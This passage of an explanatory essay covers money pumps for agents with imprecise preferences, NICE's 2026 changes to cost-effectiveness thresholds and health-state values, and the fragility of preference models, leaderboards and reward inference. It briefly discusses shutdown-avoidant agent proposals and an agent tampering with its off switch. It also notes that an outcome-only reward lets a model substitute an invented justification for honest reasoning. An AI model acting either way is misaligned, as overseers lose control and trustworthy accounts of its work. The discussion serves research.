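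Changing ranges with the stakes raises a related difficulty about independence. Suppose the company must choose now, but its choice for the important server has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking effect. If this lowers the stakes enough, the company uses the narrow range and picks the shutdown, even though it would have left the choice open if it were certain to take effect. The company also has to decide how large the stakes must be before it changes ranges, which adds another elicited input.

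### Paying for something one could have kept

The main objection to unranked options is that an agent free to pick any admissible action at each stage can end up with an outcome plainly worse than another it could have had.

1. It cancels the shutdown, which it may do because leaving the server running is also admissible.
2. A minute later it can reinstate the shutdown, but notifying customers again would cost 1. The gain from this costlier shutdown is between −16 and 18, so it is still admissible, and the assistant reinstates it.

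The assistant is now back to the shutdown it started with, but it has lost 1, whatever p is. It could repeat the cycle and lose another 1. An assistant that used a single probability would avoid this loss. At p = 0.22 it wouldn't cancel the shutdown, and at p = 0.20 it might cancel but wouldn't accept a loss to reinstate it.

This is a *money pump*, a series of choices in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole series in advance. Gustafsson points out that nothing forces the agent to lose in this version, since it could stop after cancelling. He thinks a rational agent would be cautious and never cancel, because cancelling might lead to a worse version of the shutdown and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the original one. But he then constructs a series of offers that exploits this caution. Here it is with the server's actions:

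| Offer | If the assistant accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shutdown, minus 1 | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Shutdown, minus 2 | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | Leave running | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Leave running, minus 1 | Keeps the original shutdown |

The assistant works backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 it might choose either option, since they are unranked. Declining offer 3 could therefore lead to "leave running, minus 1" and could not lead to anything it prefers to "leave running", so it would accept offer 3. At offer 2 it therefore chooses between "shutdown, minus 2" and "leave running", and might choose either. Declining offer 1 could then lead to "shutdown, minus 2" and could not lead to anything it prefers to "shutdown, minus 1". So it accepts offer 1 and loses 1, although it could have kept the original shutdown by declining all four offers.

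Elga's version uses two bets on whether it will rain. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. An agent knows she will be offered both, one right after the other. Accepting both guarantees $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever she thinks about rain. But if her probability of rain spans 10% to 80%, refusing either one is admissible when considered on its own.

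Levi accepted this consequence. He thought that an agent needn't use the same probability in both choices, and that requiring her to do so would make her judgements too rigid. His view is hard to accept when the choices are a minute apart and she knew about both beforehand.

### Can an agent respect its earlier choices?

A more promising reply is that the agent should remember what it has turned down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent chooses from the plans that are still available and acceptable, excluding any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier.

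The rule prevents the loss in all three cases. After cancelling the shutdown, the assistant can't pay to reinstate it, because keeping the original shutdown would have been better at every p. For the same reason, it can't accept offer 1 in the longer series. An agent who has refused the first bet on rain must accept the second, because refusing both is worse than accepting both. The post proves that agents using the rule avoid such losses even under uncertainty, provided their preferences contain no cycles.

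Elga and Gustafsson both object to letting the past matter in this way. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting the second bet has the same consequences whether she refused the first or never heard of it, so he doesn't see how refusing the second could be rational in one case and irrational in the other. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options that are still reachable, and treats the others as sunk costs. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this assumption as critical, and *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that money-pump arguments are not theorems because they need such assumptions. Chandler adds that at least one theory with sets of probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement, and that Elga hasn't justified the stronger one.

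The assumption seems too strong for an agent with unranked options. If Sally preferred to refuse the second bet, a rule that made her accept it would need a good defence. But she has no preference between accepting and refusing, so she gives up nothing by her own standards when she bases her choice on her earlier refusal, and she avoids a foreseeable loss. It is less clear whether *perfect* rationality requires her to do this, but someone designing an assistant doesn't need to settle that.

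Another possible objection is that an agent that sticks to its plan has ranked its options after all. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* was written to support a proposal that relies on preferential gaps to create AI agents that don't resist being switched off. In the comments, John Wentworth objects that once such an agent picks a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete, and the plan might involve tampering with the off switch. The post's author replies that choosing B over A once doesn't reveal a preference for B, since the agent might choose A if it faced the same choice again. But the author agrees that the proposal needs requirements beyond preferential gaps to make an agent safe to switch off.

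The company benefits if the assistant behaves predictably during the night. The assistant can stick to one action until morning and still decide afresh when the next suspicious login occurs.

### Would it help to rank everything?

The worst-case rule ranks every pair of actions, so it satisfies completeness. It can also do well with Elga's bets. If the agent looks ahead and counts her total winnings, she sees that accepting both guarantees $5 and takes them. Elga's *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) lists a passage about a similar rule among his paper's errors.

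But *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) shows that complete preferences don't protect an agent who dislikes unknown probabilities from money pumps. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and a bet that pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where the chance of red is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. By the worst-case rule, the coin bet is worth 50 and the urn bet 30.

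Now suppose she will learn whether the two bets match, meaning both win or both lose. If they match, they are equally good. If they don't, the urn bet wins exactly when the coin lands tails, and by symmetry she has no reason to prefer heads to tails. So whatever she learns, she will no longer prefer the coin bet.

Suppose she holds the coin bet with a fee of 1, and after learning the answer she can swap it for the urn bet without a fee. She foresees that she would swap, but she now values the urn bet at only 30, so she pays another 1 to avoid the information and keep the coin bet. She could have kept the coin bet without the second payment by accepting the information and refusing to swap.

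Elga and Gustafsson assume that an agent who uses the worst-case rule will act on her later preferences, so she could escape by sticking to a plan instead. If even a small fee still counts, she would then have to go against a preference she has at the time. An agent with unranked options only has to let the plan decide between them, so relying on earlier choices is easier to defend in her case.

### Settling the same choice repeatedly

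The assistant still has to choose when both actions are admissible, and a method that works for a single choice can lose a lot of value if the assistant reviews that choice often. Suppose it reviews the login eight times during the night, and each switch between shutting down and running reduces the total value by 2.

If the assistant tosses a coin at every review, it will switch 3.5 times on average and pay 7. Tossing once and keeping the result avoids these costs. Across many separate servers, however, repeated tosses can be a useful hedge. If the assistant shuts down a random half of the servers, the average gain per server is between −7.5 and 9.5, compared with −15 to 19 if it shuts them all down.

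If the assistant keeps the current action unless another is better throughout the range, it never switches back and forth. But two companies with the same evidence may then act differently because one company's server was already off. The assistant can also miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose it could cancel a scheduled shutdown and then rebook it with a refund of 1. It wouldn't cancel, because leaving the server running isn't clearly better, so it would miss the refund. To avoid this, it should compare whole plans instead of single steps.

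Levi's theory allows further tests to choose among the E-admissible actions. For example, the company could use the midpoint of the range, 0.22, and shut the server down. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is also too vague to support the exact betting odds that a midpoint implies. This objection is fair if the midpoint is meant as a theory of rational belief, but weaker if it is only a convention for breaking deadlocks. The convention still has a threshold, so the assistant may switch repeatedly if the midpoint keeps crossing 0.20.

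The assistant can ask a manager, who may know something it doesn't, although consulting her takes time. If she also has no preference, her answer at ten may change by midnight, and an engineer who takes over at two may reverse it again. The assistant should record the decision and its reasons, and ask again only if new evidence bears on them.

Whichever method the company uses, it can prevent most needless switching by requiring the gain from a switch to exceed its cost. Suppose the estimate of p alternates between 0.21 and 0.19 at successive reviews. An assistant that followed it would switch seven times and pay 14, even though the two actions never differ by more than 1 over the whole night. At the start of the night, a switch that costs 2 is worthwhile only if

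100p − 20 > 2 when the server is running, or 100p − 20 < −2 when it is off.

So the assistant should shut down a running server only if p is above 0.22, and restart one that is off only if p is below 0.18. Between these values it should leave the server as it is. If the gains and losses build up evenly through the night, only half of them remain at the midpoint, so the limits widen to 0.24 and 0.16. When p is a range, the assistant can require the gain to exceed the cost of switching at every value in the range. If a second warning sign raised the range to between 0.30 and 0.60 early in the night, shutting down would gain at least 10, so the assistant should shut the server down immediately.

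## What do health agencies do when a decision hangs on an elicited value?

When a company wants a health service to pay for a new medicine, a health agency has to say yes or no, and its answer can depend on how members of the public valued states of health in a survey. In England the agency is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS). In 2026 NICE changed both its decision threshold and the survey it takes these values from.

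### The price of a QALY

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in a health state valued at 0.5 counts as half. It compares a medicine with the treatment patients would otherwise get and divides the extra cost by the extra QALYs. A medicine that costs £10,000 more and gains 0.40 QALYs costs £25,000 per QALY.

For about 20 years, NICE compared this figure with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. In April 2026 the range rose to between £25,000 and £35,000. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, the research organisation OHE explains that the government announced the rise as part of a trade agreement with the United States, and asks whether any evidence lay behind the new figures. Ministers can now set the threshold under regulations described in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations*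 (2025).

NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold range to add three to five. Whether patients gain overall depends on what the NHS would otherwise have done with the money. A critic quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* thinks patients will lose more than they gain.

The calculation has the same shape as the one for the server. At any given threshold, the net benefit of a medicine is

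threshold × extra QALYs − extra cost.

At £30,000 per QALY, the medicine above has a net benefit of £12,000 − £10,000 = £2,000 per patient. The £12,000 is the QALY gain multiplied by the threshold, and the QALY gain depends on the values given to the health states.

### Replacing a survey from 1993

Those values usually come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients report how much trouble they have with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version offers three levels for each, giving 243 possible health states, and the newer one offers five, giving 3,125. A *value set* assigns a number to every state, based on interviews with the public.

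NICE's old value set is based on British fieldwork from 1993. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) explain in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that it contains a large jump. Any health state with an extreme problem in at least one area loses 0.269 on top of the deductions for each separate problem. A treatment that turns a patient's only extreme problem into a moderate one therefore raises the value of the patient's health state by at least 0.269.

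The first attempt at a five-level value set for England was published in its final form in 2018. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) used a single model to combine ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices from each of 996 usable respondents. NICE then had independent researchers inspect the data and rerun the models, as reported in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernández Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020). The researchers raised concerns about both the data and the modelling, so NICE declined to use the set and recommended a new study with stricter checks throughout. In the meantime, patients could fill in the five-level questionnaire, but analysts had to convert the answers to the 1993 values.

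The new study is *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026). Interviewers asked 1,200 people, chosen to represent the UK public, to value 102 of the states by time trade-off, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. Rowen and colleagues left out any answer that a participant wanted to reconsider on seeing it again. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities count for relatively more than before. According to Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the set.

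NICE commissioned a study of how the new values would affect past decisions, but stated in advance that the results would not influence whether it adopted them. This seems right, because an agency that chose its values by which medicines they favoured would be using its conclusions to pick its evidence. The new set has passed more checks than the old one, but that doesn't make it free of the biases in time trade-offs, and there is no true value of a health state to test it against.

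### A modest change in values, a large change in cost

The new values are moderately higher. *IMPACT OF THE NEW UK EQ-5D-5L VALUE SET* (2026), a conference abstract on patients in six countries, found average increases of 0.085 to 0.093. The benefit of a medicine that only improves quality of life is the difference in value between two health states, so an equal rise in every state would not have changed it. But worse states generally rose more, which shrank the differences.

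Here is an invented case with changes in that direction.

| | Old values | New values | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated state | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Treated state | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| QALYs from one year treated instead of untreated | 0.30 | 0.19 | −37% |
| QALYs from one extra year of life in the untreated state | 0.50 | 0.65 | +30% |

Relief of symptoms is now worth less, and an extra year of life with those symptoms is worth more.

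Biz and colleagues found this pattern in 39 decisions from 37 appraisals that NICE published between 2016 and 2024. They reran the original economic models, replacing each health value with its estimated equivalent under the new set and leaving everything else unchanged. They based the estimates on responses from 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire. The table gives the medians, as reported in NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026).

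| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

In the middle group, cost per QALY fell in seven decisions and rose in four. The last group included treatments for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and alopecia, and cost per QALY moved in the same direction in all 11 of its decisions. The sample is small, and NICE warns against generalising from it to every medicine that improves quality of life.

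For the medicine that costs £10,000 more, a 37% fall would reduce the gain from 0.40 to 0.252 QALYs. The cost per QALY would rise from £25,000, the bottom of the new range, to about £39,700, which is above the top, even though the medicine, the trial and the price are the same.

The higher threshold doesn't make up for this. A medicine with the median loss would have to cost less than about £22,000 per QALY on the old values to fall below £35,000 on the new ones, whereas the old range went up to £30,000. For a cancer medicine with the median gain, the equivalent limit on the old values has risen from £30,000 to nearly £40,000. No single adjustment to the threshold could cancel both effects. *The Impact of Moving from EQ-5D-3L to -5L in NICE Technology Appraisals* (Pennington, Hernandez-Alava and colleagues, 2018) had already reached this conclusion about the earlier five-level set.

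The public may not want this shift towards longer life. Participants in a valuation study imagine their own health, but OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* cites studies in which respondents said how the health service should treat people near the end of life. Many put quality of life ahead of extending it. OHE thinks the two results are compatible because the questions differ. But an agency that wants to follow public preferences still has to decide which question to ask, and its choice could change which medicines it favours.

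The new values can also change the weight NICE gives to the QALYs gained. NICE multiplies them by 1.2 or 1.7 if a condition is severe enough, for example if patients can expect to lose at least 12 or 18 QALYs, respectively, compared with the general population. That loss depends on the value set. A University of Sheffield analysis of the same 39 decisions found only one where the weight would fall from 1.7 to 1.2. That change alone would raise the cost per weighted QALY by 42%.

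### Would any recommendations have changed?

Biz and colleagues don't report how many of the 39 recommendations would have been different. Their published results exclude the confidential discounts that companies often give the NHS, but they found the same general trends when they repeated the analysis with the discounts included.

The value set affects only the QALYs, so if a medicine's QALY gain falls by 37%, its cost per QALY rises by 59% whatever the price. But whether that rise takes the medicine past the threshold depends on the actual price, so someone who knows only the list price can't tell whether the decision would change. If the true figure was £15,000 per QALY, for example, a 59% rise would take it to about £24,000 and the decision would stay the same.

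Pennington and colleagues applied the 2018 values to 21 comparisons from past appraisals and found that "a few interventions" moved from below the old range to above it. The drug companies' trade association, the ABPI, reviewed 71 appraisals in response to NICE's consultation. Lamb, writing for the association, reports that patients could lose access to some medicines or find it restricted, but gives no number.

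NICE, which can see the confidential prices, does not expect a significant negative effect on its recommendations. It argues that most of the medicines in the worst-affected group gain very few QALYs, so a small price cut can greatly reduce the cost per QALY. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and the size of the price cut needed depends on what the medicine replaces. To get back to £25,000 per QALY, the company in the example would have to reduce the extra cost by 37%, or £3,700. That is a price cut of about 12% if the medicine costs £30,000 and replaces one that costs £20,000, but 37% if it costs £10,000 and replaces nothing.

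A company can also aim for the top of the range, where a reduction of only £1,180 would bring the cost to £35,000 per QALY. Like locking the account in the server example, negotiating the price adds an option that may be better than either accepting or refusing the original offer. Negotiation doesn't settle who bears the loss, since a company may decide that the English market is no longer worth supplying.

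### Running the model thousands of times

The simplest way for an agency to examine an uncertain value is *scenario analysis*, in which analysts rerun the model with another plausible figure and report both results. NICE expects this when more than one plausible set of EQ-5D data is available. Scenario analysis shows whether the recommendation reverses, but not how likely the alternative figure is to be correct.

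*Probabilistic sensitivity analysis* tries to supply that. The analyst gives each uncertain input a distribution, draws a value from every distribution at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The agency can then compare the average cost with the average number of QALYs. (Averaging the cost per QALY of each run would be a mistake, since a few runs with almost no gain could dominate the result.)

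An *acceptability curve* shows, for every possible threshold, the share of runs in which the medicine is worth its cost. Suppose the QALY gain in the example is normally distributed with a mean of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.05, and the extra cost is known to be £10,000. Suppose also that the new value set shrinks every gain by 37%.

| Threshold per QALY | Gain needed | Share of runs, old values | Share of runs, new values |
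|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.50 | 2% | 0% |
| £25,000 | 0.40 | 50% | 0% |
| £30,000 | 0.33 | 91% | under 1% |
| £35,000 | 0.29 | 99% | 14% |

These curves count the runs in which a medicine wins but ignore the size of the gain or loss, which is a well-known flaw. A medicine might have a net benefit of £500 in 80% of runs and a net loss of £4,000 in the other 20%, perhaps because of an expensive complication. The curve would show an 80% chance that the medicine is worth its cost, even though the NHS would lose an average of £400 per patient. With three or more treatments, two similar ones can also split the winning runs between them, as similar candidates split the vote in an election.

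The agency should therefore choose by average net benefit and use the curve only to describe the uncertainty. Some analysts draw an acceptability *frontier*, which shows, at each threshold, the probability that the treatment with the highest average net benefit is cost-effective. This stops readers from picking a treatment with a lower average, but it doesn't show how much is lost if the choice turns out badly.

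### Why the simulation missed the new value set

At a threshold of £35,000, the table shows 99% under the old values, which would have reassured a committee, but only 14% under the new ones. In the simulation using the old values, the chance of a gain as low as 0.252 was about one in 650.

The simulation did its arithmetic correctly, but it scored every simulated patient with the same value set, so any error in that set affected every run. Its distribution for the QALY gain showed only how much the average might vary if the trial had recruited different patients. A larger trial would have made the result look even more certain, because it would have narrowed the distribution around 0.40 without bringing the gain any closer to 0.252.

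An analyst could also allow for sampling error in the valuation survey by varying the value of each health state as if the researchers had interviewed a different 1,200 people. This would help only a little, because the old and new value sets also differ in questionnaire, decade, interview method and statistical model, and resampling one survey can't reproduce those differences. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine identify study design, elicitation method and choice of model as sources of uncertainty in health values. They found few studies that had measured any of these, and the results were mostly of little direct use to people building cost-effectiveness models.

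The same thing happened on a small scale with the company's manager, who put the cost of an outage at 20 and gave nearly the same answer when asked again, but said 30 when the question changed. As in the company's case, a health agency's analysts should run the whole simulation once with each defensible value set and show the results side by side.

They could go further and average the two sets. With equal weights, the medicine gains 0.326 QALYs and costs about £30,700 per QALY, in the middle of the new range. Averaging makes sense if both surveys are imperfect measurements of what the public wants today. But the 1993 survey mostly measures what people wanted then, so giving it half the weight would be hard to defend.

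Agencies have a good reason to require one set of values for the main analysis, even though choosing it involves judgement. If companies could choose, makers of cancer drugs would submit the new values and makers of migraine drugs the old ones, because those make their medicines look better. Requiring one set prevents this, although decisions can still depend on which set the agency requires. Pennington and colleagues warned that using both sets at once would lead to inconsistent decisions.

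### Buying more evidence

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) shows whether further research could be worth its cost. At £30,000 per QALY, the example medicine has an average net benefit of £2,000 on the old values, with a standard error of £1,500. Assuming a normal distribution, learning the true QALY gain would be worth about £64 per patient, or £640,000 for 10,000 patients, and a large trial could easily cost more.

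The calculation leaves out uncertainty about the value set, as the simulation did. With the new values, the medicine's net benefit is −£2,440. If the agency thought the two sets equally likely to be right, and ignored sampling error, it would reject the medicine now, and learning which set was right would be worth £1,000 per patient. That is almost 16 times what the trial could be worth, and a valuation study would also inform decisions about other medicines. Research money may therefore do more good if spent on a survey of the public than on another trial of the drug, at least to the extent that the sets differ on a matter of fact.

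When the doubt is about a medicine's effects, an agency can use *managed access*. The NHS pays for the medicine for a limited period, normally at a confidential discount, while the company collects more data, and NICE then appraises it again. England's Cancer Drugs Fund works this way, and three of the 37 appraisals in the study by Biz and colleagues were reviews of medicines from the fund. Managed access suits a cancer drug whose trial ended before anyone could tell how much longer patients lived. One drawback is that patients and doctors come to rely on a medicine that NICE may later reject.

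Managed access can't settle a dispute about values. After collecting data for five more years, the agency might know exactly how many patients with psoriasis move from severe to slight discomfort and still not know what that improvement is worth.

### What the committee decides

NICE gives its committees a range of cost-effectiveness thresholds rather than a single one, partly so that they can consider things the model leaves out. Committees tend to require a lower cost per QALY when the evidence is weak. This is odd under expected utility theory, because uncertainty alone is no reason to reject the option with the better average outcome. The stricter requirement is easier to justify if a recommendation is hard to withdraw, or if approval would end the company's interest in doing more research.

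Discretion could make the outcome depend on which committee hears the case. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* (2026), which covers the year before the threshold changed, offers some reassurance. It found no clear trends across committees or over time in the cost per QALY they would accept. Nor did committees start accepting higher costs after the government announced the new range, although they knew it was coming. A company therefore faces much the same limit whichever committee hears its case, though this consistency doesn't show that the limit is right.

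For medicines that improve quality of life without extending it, NICE plans to train committees on the effect of the new values and remind them of the flexibility they already have, such as accepting other measures of quality of life if there is evidence that the EQ-5D is unsuitable for a condition. NICE identified people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who might otherwise be worse off. This flexibility is a sensible safeguard if the questionnaire misses something important about a disease, but it would be harder to defend if committees used it to restore the old answer whenever they disliked the new one.

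NICE proposed to leave its existing recommendations in place unless there was some other reason to reopen them. Of the two changes in 2026, it applied the higher threshold to appraisals already in progress, but proposed to use the new values only in appraisals that began after it had updated its manuals. A migraine drug already under appraisal could therefore benefit from both the new threshold and the old values. If it cost £25,000 per QALY, it would be at the bottom of the new range, while an identical drug appraised later might come out at £39,700 under the new values.

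## Can small changes in human comparisons reverse what an AI system learns?

NICE's values came from interviews in which people traded years of life against health. AI developers usually ask people only which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. A statistical model turns many such choices into scores, and developers use the scores to guide the training of an AI system or to rank existing systems.

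### From choices to scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Every option has a score s, and

chance of preferring i to j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Equal scores give a chance of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses, the zero of this scale is arbitrary, as it is for utilities.

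A reward model is a neural network that computes such a score for any response to a prompt. As *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) sets out, developers train it by minimising

−log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one),

where σ is the logistic function above. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two AI systems, fits the same model with one score per system.

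The model also fills in comparisons that nobody made. It does so by multiplying odds:

odds of i over k = odds of i over j × odds of j over k.

Suppose the company's reviewers never compare shutting the server down with leaving it running. They compare each with wiping the server, and they prefer the milder action 99% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 for shutting down over wiping, and 1 to 99 for wiping over leaving it running. Under the model, multiplying these gives the odds for shutting down over leaving it running, which are 1 to 1. If the reviewers instead prefer shutting down to wiping 99.9% of the time, those odds rise to about 10 to 1, and the model implies that 91% would prefer shutting the server down to leaving it running. The difference is nine votes in a thousand comparisons between shutting down and wiping.

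### Why near-certain preferences are fragile

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that this happens in any model that treats the two options symmetrically and in which the probability of preferring an option rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with its lead in score, not just the logistic one. Such a curve has to flatten near 0 and 1, so a tiny change in probability there corresponds to a large change in score. If a second near-certain preference brings the total back to the steep middle of the curve, the implied probability changes a lot, and this amplification has no upper limit.

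In the Bradley–Terry model, a tenfold amplification requires one preference probability to be below 1/11 or above 10/11 and the other to be close to the opposite extreme. By the paper's formula, such combinations make up only about 0.3% of all possible pairs of probabilities. Real preferences aren't spread evenly, however, and reviewers are likely to be almost unanimous about actions like wiping a server.

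Xu and Kankanhalli also trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100%, in steps of five percentage points, and included no comparisons between the first and third. Fairly small changes in the data moved the trained model from almost never preferring one animal over another to almost always preferring it. But some of these shifts occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, perhaps because of the model's existing biases. The steps were also too large to test the theory closely, since under the formula most of the change in preference between the first and third animals occurs within the first step. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that trained models' preferences can shift sharply than it is for the proof's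 explanation of why. The theory also doesn't cover people with circular preferences.

Random errors do less damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected labels in a randomly chosen share of a training set. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one. Halving the gap is a lenient test, though, because 11% of preferences had already flipped with only 10% of labels swapped.

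### Two votes out of 57,477

On a leaderboard, upsets are the most influential votes. A vote moves a system's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted chance of winning, so a system with a 95% chance of winning loses 19 times as much from a defeat as it gains from a win.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. They couldn't try every set, since 57,477 votes contain more than 1.6 billion pairs alone. Their method takes a shortcut:

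1. Fit the scores to all the votes and start with the leader's closest rival.
2. Estimate from the slope of the fit how much removing each vote would change the gap between the two.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and fit the scores again.
4. If the order hasn't reversed, move on to the next closest rival.

The second fit ensures that every reversal the method reports is real. The method can still miss reversals, because several votes may matter together even when none looks influential alone.

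| Source of comparisons | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker systems. Removing those votes moved that version above another version of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which favoured the GPT-4 answer both times.

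MT-bench uses 80 questions designed to separate systems on skills such as reasoning and mathematics, and most of its judges are graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the questions and judges explain its stability. But it also covers only six systems, so its top two may have been further apart. The basketball results support this second explanation, because their ranking is fragile even though careless voters can't affect it.

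### How far apart were the two systems?

Two votes can reverse only a very small lead. Suppose a system has 2,000 votes and typically wins 70% of them. Removing two defeats in contests it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by roughly

2 × 0.95 / (2,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.0045.

A system with a lead of that size would win 50.1% of direct comparisons, and the lead is about a tenth of the standard error of the score. A user who chose the worse of two such systems would lose almost nothing, so the 0.003% figure reflects how close the systems were more than it reflects the quality of the votes.

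Other results from the same study support this. Changing the leader required removing 38 votes when the runner-up was excluded from the data, and 63 when the second to fifth systems were excluded. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other platform, the leader stayed the same in every trial. The worst case still matters if someone can choose which votes to tamper with. Huang and colleagues cite research in which adding a few hundred rigged votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings.

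*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulates a near tie between two models, whose true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5% on a test of 500 tasks. The winner's true rate averages 50.28%, so the better model wins only about 56% of the time. Picking the winner loses an average of 0.22 percentage points compared with always picking the better model. The winner's measured score averages 51.5%, so the optimizer's curse inflates it by about 1.2 points.

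Recent LLM rankings are also fragile where models nearly tie. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) changed which questions counted on five benchmarks. The overall rankings remained stable, but on four of the benchmarks, models within one percentage point of each other swapped places more often than expected by chance.

The choice between two actions can still matter when the votes are tied. If every security manager prefers to shut the server down and every sales manager prefers to leave it running, equal numbers of each give both actions the same score. One more vote then decides what the assistant learns, even though nobody thinks the actions are equally good.

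### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Developers can also infer values from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's actions, which assigns a number to each action they might take. This requires a model of how people act on their preferences. A common model assumes that people choose better actions more often, but every such model is partly wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that tiny errors can produce a very wrong reward. In the simplest case, a manager who barely prefers shutting down does so on 50.1% of similar nights, and one who barely prefers the opposite does so on 49.9%, so they behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences. Confusing the two may be harmless because neither manager cares much, but Skalse and Abate's measure of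 error compares how two rewards rank courses of action and ignores how much is at stake.

Skalse and Abate's result on discounting is more worrying. A discount rate of 0.96 means that a reward one step later is worth 96% as much as one now. Suppose a reward function gives 960 for entering some state and −1,000 for leaving it a step later. For someone with a discount rate of 0.96, these rewards cancel out and don't affect behaviour. At a rate of 0.95, each visit is worth 960 − 950 = 10. Since the cancelling rewards could be any size, any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can lead to a very wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about how actions affect the world. Misjudging how random people's choices are doesn't cause this problem in the standard models, because it only rescales the reward.

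Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a case where a small error in the model of behaviour is disastrous, but it relies on altering behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between true and assumed behaviour.

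The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure used earlier for probabilities, and c is larger when different rewards lead to more sharply different behaviour. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. In simulations and in a lunar-landing game with real players, small errors in the model of behaviour did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

The bound assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes the offsetting bonuses and penalties behind Skalse and Abate's result. A developer can rely on the bound only if something other than the behaviour, such as a limit on the form of the reward, has already ruled out these bonuses and penalties. Skalse and Abate also suggest such limits, but warn that the limits must not exclude the true reward.

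### When a reward error changes the best policy

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that if the reward for each step is off by at most e, and the discount factor is γ, then the value of taking any action and acting optimally afterward is off by at most e/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, errors of 0.1 per step can add up to 10. These values change at most in proportion to the error, but the best policy can change abruptly where two actions tie. If the reward is nearly right everywhere, this change loses little value, as with other errors near a tie.

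In Xu's main examples, the reward leaves something out. If a model earns 1 for a correct final answer and nothing for its reasoning, an honest derivation earns the same reward as a shortcut followed by an invented justification. A slight change in the reward can move the model from one to the other, which may matter a great deal to people who rely on the reasoning.

Xu also trained a large model with separate rewards for safety, human values and general quality. A slight change to the safety reward led to large differences on a range of tests, and so did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. But the experiment compared only one trained model per condition, and training runs differ by chance, so it's hard to tell how much of the differences came from the changes.

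### Which remedies help?

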